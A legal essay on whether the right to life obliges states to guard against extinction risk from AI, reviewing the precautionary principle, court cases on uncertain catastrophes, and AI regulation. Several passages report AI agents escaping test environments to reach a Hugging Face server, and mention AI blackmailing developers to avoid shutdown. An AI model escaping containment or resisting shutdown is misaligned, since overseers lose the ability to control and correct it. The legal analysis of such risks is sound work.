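Whether extinction is a reasonably foreseeable result of AI is therefore a hard question, and Druzin and colleagues make it harder than necessary. They distinguish between risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible but of unclear likelihood, and risks whose existence is disputed. They put extinction from AI in the third group, which makes it difficult to call foreseeable. But they also say experts generally agree that the risk is above zero, which would put it in the second group. The second group fits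 better, and placing the risk there gives governments less of an excuse for doing nothing.

The evidence has also changed since the article appeared in 2025. Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and gained full access to a server belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. OpenAI revealed this in July 2026, and Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. These incidents do not show that AI will kill everyone, but a government can no longer claim that a loss of control is unforeseeable.

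### What states would have to do

Druzin and colleagues base the content of the duty on decisions about other dangerous activities. A state must keep assessing the risks and must pass laws on how companies obtain licences, operate safely and submit to supervision. It must also compel companies to take practical measures to protect the people they endanger.

A government might require a licence for every AI training run above a certain size. To get one, a company would have to pay for independent tests, keep the model on computers with no internet connection and admit inspectors. If an AI system killed people without ending humanity, the state would have to investigate, prosecute anyone at fault and make sure victims' families had a remedy. Druzin and colleagues argue that a developer who knows a system's effects are unpredictable and builds it anyway deserves more blame, whereas some scholars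 have suggested that developers are less responsible for harm they could not predict.

Each state could choose its own means, and the article does not propose particular rules. The committee also limits the duty to reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on the state. A government that took such measures would not have violated anyone's right to life if a disaster still occurred.

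The duty therefore sets only a minimum standard. A court could find a violation if a government had no rules for companies that train the most capable models. It could hardly order the two-year pause discussed earlier, because the government could reply that licensing was a reasonable alternative. A utilitarian might demand much more, since she would want the government to keep reducing the risk as long as each further reduction did more good than harm.

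### Whether precaution is a general principle of international law

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. Under the declaration, states may not use scientific doubt to justify delaying "cost-effective" measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Treaties on climate change, biodiversity and fish stocks contain similar rules. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement also lets governments provisionally restrict food imports when the evidence about their safety is insufficient.

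Druzin and colleagues note that precaution has spread into public health, and conclude that it is now a general principle of international law that also applies to dangerous technologies. They add that precaution was always meant to protect people as well as nature, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

In her 2015 outline, Vöneky reached the opposite conclusion, that precaution binds states only in specific areas of international environmental law and that no general principle requires them to reduce existential risks. Some of the authorities in Druzin and colleagues' footnotes support her. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised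 it as a general or customary rule. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it covers only the environment.

Support for precaution has grown since then. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary international law, and in 2024 it held that states must take this approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. But both opinions concern the environment, so they do little to answer Vöneky's objection.

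Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. Druzin and colleagues describe three versions, which would have very different consequences for AI:

| Version of the principle | Consequence for AI | Legal support |
|---|---|---|
| States must act despite scientific doubt | Governments have to regulate dangerous AI | Some courts, in cases on the environment and health |
| Whoever creates the danger must prove it is safe | No company may release a model until it has shown that the model is harmless | Weak; the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills |
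| States may act despite scientific doubt | Governments are free to restrict AI without proof that it is dangerous | Strongest, including in trade law |

Permission to act still helps governments that already want to regulate. If France banned an American AI model, for example, the United States might complain that the ban broke trade rules. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority of scientists, and France could do the same. But Druzin and colleagues need a duty that also binds governments that don't want to regulate.

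Vöneky looked for the duty in human rights law itself. Following her approach, a lawyer would argue only that states must protect life against foreseeable threats, and that AI is one. This avoids the dispute over whether precaution is a general principle, but it protects less, because a state would have no duty to act against a danger too speculative to be foreseeable. For AI this may matter little, because the heads of leading AI companies now warn publicly about the danger.

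### From pollution to AI

Even if the right to life requires precaution, it may require it only against environmental harm. The UN Human Rights Committee endorses the precautionary approach in a paragraph on climate change and pollution, where it reasons that states' duties under environmental law should inform the right to life. The committee was partly holding governments to promises they had already made in environmental treaties, and they have made no comparable promise about extinction from AI.

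Other parts of the general comment are closer to AI. The committee wants states to prepare for radioactive accidents and for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. It also holds that states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, unless someone has established that their use would respect the right to life. This is stricter than ordinary precaution, because it rules the weapons out until there is evidence in their favour. Although this rule applies only to weapons, it shows that the committee was willing to demand caution about a new technology before that technology had killed many people.

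The committee has also dealt with threats to all of humanity. Its General Comment 14 of 1984, reprinted in *General Comments and Recommendations*, described the development and possession of nuclear weapons as "among the greatest threats to the right to life". The current comment requires states to stop such weapons from spreading and to guard against their accidental use. This shows that human rights law can apply to a danger so large that no single victim stands out. The analogy is imperfect, since the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what nuclear weapons do.

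Druzin and colleagues compare AI with climate change in the early 1990s, when the science was less settled. A diplomat speaking for small island states said in 1991 that they could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." With AI, too, the evidence that finally convinced everyone might be the catastrophe itself. But seas rise gradually, so governments can measure the damage and tighten their rules as it grows, whereas Druzin and colleagues fear that humanity may get only one chance to control a superintelligent system. Having only one chance makes caution more important, but it also means there may be little direct evidence beforehand.

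AI also differs from most pollution because it may save many lives. UNESCO has encouraged governments to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance by limiting outbreaks of disease. When a factory poisons a river, a court can put the neighbours' lives before the owner's profits, but a court reviewing a ban on all advanced AI would have to weigh the lives the ban might protect against those AI might save. The right to life therefore gives better support to rules that reduce the danger while medical work continues, such as requirements for secure testing, than to a total ban.

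### Cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis

Opponents of AI regulation, including McGinnis, argue that its costs are certain and its benefits speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that international law does not require precautions to pass a cost-benefit test. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, and a measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given goal. To pass a cost-benefit test, the goal must also be worth the cost of reaching it.

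Suppose a government wants to cut the annual chance that a dangerous model escapes its test environment from 10% to 1%. Testing models on isolated computers would achieve this for $2 billion, while a ban on training would achieve at least as much for $500 billion. The government can identify isolated computers as the cost-effective choice without estimating how much harm an escape would do.

A cost-benefit analyst does need that estimate. If an escape would cause $10 billion of damage, reducing its probability by nine percentage points is worth $900 million, which is less than even the isolated computers cost. But if an escape also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 340 million Americans, the same reduction would be worth about another $306 billion, at $10 million per life. The computers would then be well worth buying, so the analyst's conclusion depends on a probability that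 nobody can measure.

Druzin and colleagues also claim the support of Cass Sunstein, although their opponents often cite his criticism of the precautionary principle. His anti-catastrophe principle, discussed earlier, does support precautions against AI, but he also wants regulators to consider how much precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

Cost-effectiveness alone cannot replace those considerations, because someone still has to choose the goal. If the goal were to eliminate every risk of extinction from AI, a worldwide ban might be the only way to do it, and the ban would count as cost-effective however many medicines it delayed. In human rights law, the proportionality test and the rule against disproportionate burdens prevent this result. Costs matter under both standards, but a utilitarian government may do nothing if the expected gains from AI exceed the expected losses,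 while the duty to protect life requires a government to take reasonable precautions even then.

### Türk's speech and open letter

On 7 September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, came close to adopting this view of states' duties. He told the UN Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". According to the UN Geneva office's record, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, he called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety. He wanted the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines that no developer may cross. He also wanted independent checks and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

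Türk considers an AI system "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. A ban on releasing such systems could be one of the red lines. The ban would be more definite than the duty Druzin and colleagues describe, because a company could not argue that a particular model's benefits justified an exception.

A week later Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and argued that the few states that host leading companies have a "particular obligation" to hold them to account. He wants these states to verify what companies' models can do, make companies report serious incidents, and require human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for ways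 its product could violate rights and acts on what it finds. Like Vöneky, Türk thinks people should judge AI and its regulation primarily by their effects on human rights.

His use of "existential" is looser than the definitions given earlier. The letter refers to "existential risks to every aspect of our lives", including threats to food, privacy and health. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that his speech did not explain what the risks were, and that a spokeswoman mentioned damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. A long power cut or a weakened parliament would be very serious, but humanity would survive either. His statements therefore give only limited support to the claim that human rights law is concerned with extinction in particular.

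The High Commissioner cannot make binding law, so the letter does not create the obligation it describes. It could still matter in a dispute over whether a threat was reasonably foreseeable, because a government that received the letter and did nothing could not easily claim that it had not been warned.

### The people AI affects now

Some human rights advocates think the focus on catastrophe is a mistake. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), published nine days after Türk's letter, argues that warnings about runaway systems and extinction have crowded out discussion of what AI is already doing to people and their rights. Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, wrote it with Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University.

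Some critics object to treating risk as an objective property of an AI model, because companies and researchers choose which dangers to name and measure. Words like "mitigation" and "safeguard" also suggest that the solution is technical. The company's own experts then take charge of the problem, and few people ask who is accountable or what the victims should receive.

Domino and Weedon's example is the Hugging Face incident. News reports described a rogue agent and an AI out of control. An independent investigation described several human decisions that contributed to the breach, but it excluded OpenAI's governance from its scope. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May, two months before the company disclosed the incident.

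This criticism leaves the argument from the right to life intact and in one respect strengthens it. The duty to protect applies to governments and, through them, to companies, so a court would examine exactly the human decisions that Domino and Weedon describe. If someone had died, it would matter a great deal what OpenAI's staff knew in May and whether any law required them to report it.

The disagreement is about priorities. A regulator that can afford 100 inspectors could send them to AI laboratories, or to welfare offices where faulty software is cutting off disabled people's benefits. People who lost their benefits can prove what happened, identify who is responsible and ask a court for compensation, whereas nobody could sue after an extinction. Lawsuits will therefore tend to draw attention to present harm, even if the future danger is greater.

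Domino and Weedon are right that a government should not neglect people whom AI has already harmed in welfare offices because of a threat that may never materialise. But the right to life also protects those people, and everyone else alive today, from being killed by AI in 2036. Reporting rules and due diligence could help with present harms and future threats. When the two compete for the same inspectors, human rights law requires the government to take reasonable steps on each, but does not specify how to divide the inspectors between them.

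## How courts have judged uncertain and catastrophic risks

No court seems to have decided whether a state must protect people from extinction by AI. But judges have ruled on other dangers that were enormous, uncertain or both, including one alleged threat to the whole planet.

### The collider that might destroy the Earth

CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. Some physicists thought the collisions might create microscopic black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one of these would grow until it destroyed the Earth, perhaps within five years. CERN is immune from national courts, so she asked the German courts to make Germany, a CERN member state, press for a limit on the collider's energy that would last until someone had refuted her warning empirically.

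Most physicists saw no danger. The collider might not produce black holes, and a theory of Stephen Hawking's predicted that any it did produce would evaporate immediately. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm. Certain very dense stars also still exist, which they would not if such black holes could destroy them.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court, rejected the woman's complaint as inadmissible. Yet the principles it set out are more favourable to claimants than the result suggests:

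1. The greater the possible loss of life, the lower the probability at which the state must act.
2. If a scientific project could cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" size, current science must practically exclude that outcome.
3. If scientists discuss a coherent way in which such a disaster could happen, or experts cannot fully rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.
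4. Citizens have to accept the residual risks that remain beyond reasonable scientific doubt, because no one can ever exclude every conceivable harm.

The woman lost because she had not given a coherent account of the danger. Even the few scientists on her side claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. She added ideas of her own, such as an "atto-quasar", that nobody had published or worked out. The court held that a claimant cannot meet the requirement of coherence by challenging the state to prove her wrong. Otherwise, anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster. The requirement was the same however large the alleged disaster.

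The German court's first principle resembles an expected-value calculation, since a larger harm makes up for a lower probability. But the court does not accept an incoherent warning, however large the predicted harm. If a stranger announced, without explanation, that a new telescope would destroy the world, the court would give the claim no weight, while a utilitarian who gave it a one-in-a-billion chance would have to count eight expected deaths.

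Once a warning is coherent, the court's standard may be stricter than a utilitarian's. An AI project might save 100,000 lives but carry a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now. Counting only those lives would favour the project. A judge following the German decision would ask whether the scientific evidence practically ruled out extinction, though the court did not specify what probability would satisfy that test.

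A claimant worried about AI could probably meet the requirement that defeated the complaint about CERN. Scientists have published detailed accounts of how people might lose control of AI, and the AI researchers in the 2023 survey were more worried about AI than any comparable group of physicists was about the collider. AI companies also could not easily show that science has practically excluded the danger.

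Even so, the claimant might not get much. The German court leaves the assessment of disputed science to the government and checks only whether officials made that assessment responsibly. It finds a breach of the duty to protect life if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are completely unsuitable or inadequate. A government that had consulted experts and adopted safety rules would probably win, even if a stricter rule would have been wiser. The claim would be stronger if the government were training the dangerous model itself, because the court holds that a state must not take part in such an activity.

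The decision contrasts the collider with nuclear power. Everyone agreed that a reactor contains deadly radioactive material, so the earlier nuclear cases were about whether engineers could control it. The collider dispute was about whether there was any danger to control. AI falls between the two. Experts disagree about whether future systems could kill everyone, but AI agents have already escaped from test environments, so the difficulty of controlling them is real.

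### How a judge can assess science

The American law professor Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asked how a court should handle a request to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The physics is too difficult for judges to evaluate, and many of the physicists who understand it have an interest in the experiment going ahead. Expected value is not much help if the court treats the end of the world as an infinite loss, because any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected loss. The court would have to stop every experiment with the slightest chance of ending the world.

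Johnson proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is well tested, whether earlier safety assessments contained mistakes, and whether the assessors had reasons to overlook a problem. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) adds that how people frame a question about risk can shield an experiment from challenge. He still thinks courts "can and must" evaluate such dangers, using qualitative reasoning where numbers are unreliable.

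The reliability of the assessment can matter more than the figure it contains. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such report in 10,000 contains a serious error. If the true risk in those cases is one in 1,000, the error alone contributes

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000,

which is 100 times the reported risk. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues made this argument about the collider. It does not show that the collider was dangerous, since the stars and cosmic rays provided evidence that did not depend on one calculation. But it does show why a court should be wary of a single reassuring number.

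Courts have generally relied on the scientific consensus. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a higher administrative court in Münster rejected a German woman's appeal based on CERN's own safety reports from 2003 and 2008. In the United States, a retired nuclear safety officer and a Spanish journalist also sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider. According to Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, the judge found that they had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and had sued the wrong party, because the US government did not control the collider.

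Johnson's questions would be useful in a case about AI, where companies run many of the safety tests on their own models. A judge could ask who chose the tests, whether outsiders could repeat them and whether staff were free to report bad results. CERN's physicists said their machine was safe, which was in their interest. Several leaders of AI companies, by contrast, warn that their products could be catastrophic, although a reassuring answer would protect them from regulation. Some critics reply that such warnings advertise how powerful the products are, so a court would also want evidence from people who don't sell AI.

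### French nuclear tests

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume underground nuclear tests at two atolls in the South Pacific. Residents of Tahiti complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the tests threatened their right to life. They feared that radioactive material would leak into the sea and contaminate fish, causing cancers that might take 10 to 30 years to appear. They also argued that the explosions would crack the atolls and make a catastrophic accident more likely.

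France replied that the level of radioactive caesium in French Polynesia was a third of that in mainland France, and that independent scientists had visited the site. The residents' lawyer pointed out that some of the reports France relied on also warned of leaks.

In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee declared a right-to-life complaint inadmissible. The committee held that claimants must show that a state has already harmed their rights or that there is a "real threat" that it will, and that these two had shown neither. It called the claim about a catastrophic accident "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not determine whether the claim was correct. The committee repeated its 1984 warning about nuclear weapons, but that general statement did not help the claimants.

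The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the European court, had already turned down a nearly identical case. European Sources Online reports that the Commission considered "mere suspicion or conjecture" insufficient and declined to judge the competing scientific reports.

These decisions treat scientific disagreement differently from the German one. In Germany, a serious dispute among experts about an apocalyptic danger can trigger the state's duty to act, whereas the UN committee treated the dispute in the Tahitian case as a reason not to decide. If the committee took the same approach to AI, a government could defeat a claim about extinction by showing that respected scientists reject it. The committee has since adopted the broader test of reasonably foreseeable threats, but in 2019 it still cited the Tahitian case for the rule that a claimant must face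 an existing or imminent threat.

### Rising seas in Kiribati and the Torres Strait

The committee's later cases on climate change involved much less scientific doubt. Ioane Teitiota came from Kiribati, a Pacific country whose islands rise no more than about three metres above the sea. New Zealand refused him asylum and deported him in September 2015. He argued that deportation endangered his life because salt water was ruining wells and crops, people were killing each other over land, and the country would be uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years.

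In its *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that rising seas would probably make Kiribati uninhabitable, and that living conditions in a disappearing country could violate the right to life before it was under water. It still found no breach, because the claimant, Teitiota, had to show a risk that was real, reasonably foreseeable and personal to him. He had never been involved in a land dispute, and although water rationing was a hardship, he had not proved that the water was insufficient or unsafe. The committee also thought that 10 to 15 years left time for Kiribati and other countries to protect the population or move it elsewhere.

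Two members dissented. Vasilka Sancin thought New Zealand should have had to prove that the family would have safe drinking water. Duncan Laki Muhumuza compared the deportation to "forcing a drowning person back into a sinking vessel". The majority would have overturned New Zealand's decision only if it was clearly arbitrary or seriously mistaken. This limit would not apply to a complaint against a government that had never assessed the danger.

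Eight Indigenous people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait brought a stronger case against Australia, for themselves and six children. Floods had destroyed family graves and one claimant's home, and salt had ruined gardens. The islanders said Australia had not built adequate sea walls or cut its emissions enough.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2023), adopted in July 2022, found that Australia had violated the Torres Strait Islanders' rights to private life, family and home, and to enjoy their minority culture. Islanders had been raising the problem since the 1990s, and Australia could not explain why it had taken so long to build the seawalls.

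The committee rejected the complainants' right-to-life claim because they had not shown a threat to their own health or a foreseeable risk of physical danger. It also repeated that there was still time to act over the next 10 to 15 years, and noted that Australia was building the sea walls. Five of the 18 members who took part would have found a breach of the right to life. Another member, Carlos Gómez Martínez, dissented in the opposite direction. He could not see why the same walls were good enough to protect life but not to protect homes and culture.

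Supporters of a duty to reduce existential risk can therefore cite the Torres Strait case to show that the right to life covers slow and distant dangers, but not as an example of a state that breached that right. A government could use the committee's reasoning about time to argue that an AI catastrophe is ten years away and that it will regulate before then. This argument would be less convincing than it was for rising seas, because AI might become dangerous within months, nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent of a sea wall, and a government cannot move its population to escape human extinction. A committee that understood these differences might accept a claim earlier, but claimants would first have to convince it that the danger exists.

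### Who can sue in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2024, in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women and four individual women. Older women are especially likely to die in heatwaves, and the applicants argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Swiss decisions had gone against them since April 2017, when a government department rejected their request on the ground that they had no right to bring it (University of Victoria, 2026).

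In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life and the right of access to a court. Switzerland had missed earlier emissions targets and had not properly worked out how much it could still emit. The court did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

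There was strong evidence that climate change was dangerous. An international scientific body had documented the harm, and governments had accepted its findings and promised in treaties to respond. It was harder to decide who could complain. The court does not allow an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit brought in the public interest by someone who is not personally affected. Since climate change affects everyone to some extent, the judges worried that an unlimited right to sue would let people use the courts to make general policy.

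The judges therefore required individuals to show that climate change exposes them to particularly intense harm and that they have a pressing need for personal protection. None of the four women met this test. The association could sue on behalf of people whose rights were at risk, partly because climate cases are complex and expensive, and partly because future generations will bear much of the harm but have no vote today. But the judges held that a state's obligations under the convention are to people alive today.

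This test requires claimants to show that they are especially at risk, which no individual could do in a claim about extinction. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would not endanger an 80-year-old woman in Geneva more than anybody else. The more evenly a danger threatens the whole population, the harder it becomes for any one person to sue. A utilitarian would find this perverse, because a danger to everyone is worse than a danger to a few. The court's defence is that elected governments should decide policies that affect everyone, while judges check that governments stay within the law. The judges said this applies even though climate change may pose "existential risks for humankind" in the longer term.

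An association might avoid the problem, but the judges based their exception on special features of climate change and soon showed that it would not automatically apply elsewhere.

### Toxic waste in Italy

For decades, criminal groups dumped, buried and burned waste on private land in part of Campania, southern Italy. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025), about 2.9 million people live in the area, where investigators had recorded polluted groundwater and an increase in cancer. The court held unanimously that Italy had violated the right to life. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) describes this as the court's first such finding in a pollution case.

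Italy could not avoid responsibility by arguing that nobody had proved how the waste affected each claimant's health. Barristers at Blackstone Chambers explain that the judges took a precautionary approach to this scientific uncertainty. The authorities had known about the general danger for many years, so doubts about particular illnesses did not remove their duty to act. The court told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public source of information about the pollution.

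The right to complain remained narrow in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about toxic waste. The European Court of Human Rights rejected claims by associations and by individuals who lived outside the municipalities that Italy had officially listed as affected. An association worried about AI would have to persuade the court that AI is more like climate change, over which the court has allowed associations to bring claims, than like toxic waste.

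Like climate change, AI could affect everyone. But the European Court of Human Rights developed special rules for climate cases because emissions come from countless sources, including farms, homes and cars. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so it would be easier to connect a disaster to a state's failure to regulate. The claimant's main difficulty would be proving the danger before a disaster happened.

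The Italian case is the best precedent for precaution, but it does not fully solve this problem. The judges knew that the waste was there and that such waste can kill. They were uncertain only about how much it had harmed particular people. With extinction from AI, nobody doubts who the victims would be, but experts disagree about how likely it is.

### The International Court of Justice on climate change

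On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for it in 2023, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges unanimously held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. They linked this duty to precaution, so a government cannot wait for full scientific certainty before acting. They also held that states must protect the climate to guarantee human rights.

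Nobody had to prove that they were a victim, because the General Assembly was asking a legal question rather than complaining about a particular injury. On causation, the judges said that a state owes compensation only if there is a sufficiently direct and certain link between its wrongful conduct and the damage. But a state can breach its duty of due diligence before anyone proves such damage.

The General Assembly could ask for a similar opinion on AI, which would avoid the Strasbourg court's restrictions on who can sue. The opinion would not be binding, although governments and national courts might rely on it. On climate change, the judges had several treaties, decades of negotiations and scientific reports whose main conclusions governments had approved. But on catastrophic harm from AI, they would have to rely largely on declarations, such as the one many governments signed at Bletchley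 Park in Britain in 2023.

### Where AI would fall

The decisions on individual complaints do not become more favourable as the alleged harm grows:

| Case | Alleged danger | How certain the danger was | Decision on the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 2010 | Destruction of the Earth | Most physicists considered it refuted | Inadmissible |
| French nuclear tests, 1996 | Cancer and a catastrophic accident | Scientists disagreed | Inadmissible |
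| Kiribati, 2019 | Loss of a country in 10 to 15 years | The committee accepted it | No breach |
| Torres Strait, 2022 | Loss of islands in 10 to 15 years | Australia's own agency recognised the threat | No breach, but breaches of other rights |
| Swiss climate policy, 2024 | Deaths and illness from heat | Scientists and governments agreed | Not decided, but breaches of other rights |
| Waste in Italy, 2025 | Cancer and other illness | The general danger was known, but not its effect on each person | Breach |

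Courts act most readily when a government has accepted that a danger exists but done little about it for years. They tolerate uncertainty about exactly who will suffer or how badly, but are much less willing to settle a dispute over whether the danger exists. They also count measures a government has begun in its favor, even late ones.

The present evidence that AI could cause extinction is much stronger than the evidence that the collider was dangerous, but weaker than the evidence of harm from the Italian waste dumps. The warnings are coherent, many relevant experts take them seriously, and some governments have acknowledged them. But experts still disagree widely about the risk, and no AI disaster has killed people on a scale that would help settle the argument. A German court could consider the danger serious enough to require precautions. The UN committee might still find it too controversial,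 and the Strasbourg court would probably reject an individual's complaint without deciding how dangerous AI is.

If a claimant overcame these obstacles, a court would most likely order a government that had no safeguards to assess the risk and adopt some. None of the decisions suggests that judges would go further and set a maximum size for training runs.

Courts can also rule too late. The Swiss women waited almost seven years from the first decision against them to their victory in Strasbourg. France had finished its nuclear tests months before the UN committee ruled, and the committee had twice refused to ask it to stop in the meantime. In the CERN case, the German judges let the woman challenge the refusal of an emergency order without waiting for a full trial, because a later judgment would have been useless to her if the catastrophe she feared had already happened. A company can train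 a new AI model in months, so a claimant would need an emergency order too, at the stage when the evidence is thinnest.

Her chances would be better if she complained about a smaller danger from the same model. Suppose a hospital patient shows that an AI agent has already broken into computers like those that run his ventilator, and that the government has ignored the incident. He is personally exposed to a documented danger that the state knows about. If a court ordered the government to require secure testing, it would be protecting him from a power cut, but the same testing might also prevent a much larger disaster that no judge had been willing to consider.

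## Which standard AI laws use in 2026

Lawmakers can regulate AI before anyone proves an injury in court. Few AI laws name a moral theory, so the best evidence of a law's standard is what it requires officials and companies to check for. Some laws require them to check for violations of rights, and others for a certain number of deaths or for costs that exceed benefits.

### The OECD principles

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI. They are soft law, which means governments have agreed to them but they are not legally binding. Under them, organisations that develop or run AI should promote well-being, respect human rights, explain their systems' results, keep the systems safe and be accountable. The principles include both well-being, which a utilitarian would favour, and human rights,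 but do not set which takes priority.

Vöneky assessed the principles in 2020, when 43 states had accepted them. She granted that soft law is quick to write and can show what states already agree on, but she thought the principles were too weakly worded. For example, safeguards for human control need only be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", and the principle on accountability does not mention legal liability. The 50-member expert group that helped draft the principles included people from IBM, Google and Facebook, so she did not consider its advice entirely independent. Her main objection was that the recommendations to governments cover investment, skills and cooperation, but not the duty to protect human rights. She feared that shifting responsibility from states to companies would weaken that duty.

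Governments have since done part of what Vöneky asked. In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that centres on human rights and requires uses of AI to be proportionate. This is close to the declaration she had proposed. In May 2024, the OECD added to its AI principles that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This is relevant to loss of control, but the principles still do not mention extinction. The biggest change since 2020 is that some of the rules are now binding law.

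### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024), a 46-state organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Canada, Japan and eight other non-member states took part in the negotiations.

The convention's stated standard is human rights, together with democracy and the rule of law. If an immigration office wanted to use AI to sort asylum claims, its government would have to ensure that someone identified how the system might violate applicants' rights, recorded those risks and, where appropriate, tested the system before its first use. Applicants would need an authority they could complain to and enough information to contest a decision.

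Consequences count within this test. Article 16 of the treaty ties precautions to the severity and probability of harm. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds that whether the harm is reversible also matters, and that an assessment may consider "projected benefits for society as a whole". This matches Vöneky's approach.

Druzin and colleagues criticise the convention for not specifically addressing existential risk. Its negotiators drew on the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but they did not include this warning in the convention. A lawyer could still use the right to life to argue that the convention covers extinction. However, according to its explanatory report, the convention applies existing human rights obligations to AI and is not meant to create new ones. The lawyer's argument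 therefore works only if the right to life already obliges states to reduce existential risk.

Under Article 16, governments must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Each government decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks and suggests checking whether milder measures are available, much like the necessity step of the proportionality test. It also recommends regular reviews, so that governments can lift a ban once the danger has fallen. Two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same face recognition system without breaching the article, so it falls well short of the common red lines Türk wants. The article concerns uses of AI, whereas the two-year pause discussed earlier would stop training.

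### Exemptions and ratification

The convention does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exception for testing could matter a great deal for existential risk, because research on a model that might escape during a test and harm people is not exempt. But a government that considers the tests safe will treat the research as exempt, so whether the convention applies depends on the disputed question of how dangerous AI is.

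The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still comply with other human rights law. A military laboratory would therefore have to respect the right to life, but it would not have to follow the convention's rules on risk assessment. Vöneky observed in 2020 that states resist rules on AI when they see a threat to economic growth or national security.

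A government may either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway and the European Union (EU) have promised to apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database showed no other ratifications by 23 October (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not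 take effect until April 2027.

### Everyday harms in the EU AI Act

The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation and trade within the EU. Vöneky wanted regulators to sort AI systems by their possible effects on rights, and the act does roughly that.

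The EU AI Act's strictest rules, which have applied since February 2025, ban practices including some forms of social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and most uses of AI to read employees' emotions. A company cannot defend any of these by showing that the benefits exceed the harm.

The rules on live face recognition combine a ban with a proportionality test. Police generally may not use it in public places, but a member state can allow it for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. The police must show that using it is strictly necessary. They must consider how serious and how likely the harm would be without it, as well as the effects on the rights of everyone the cameras scan. They also need permission beforehand from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases.

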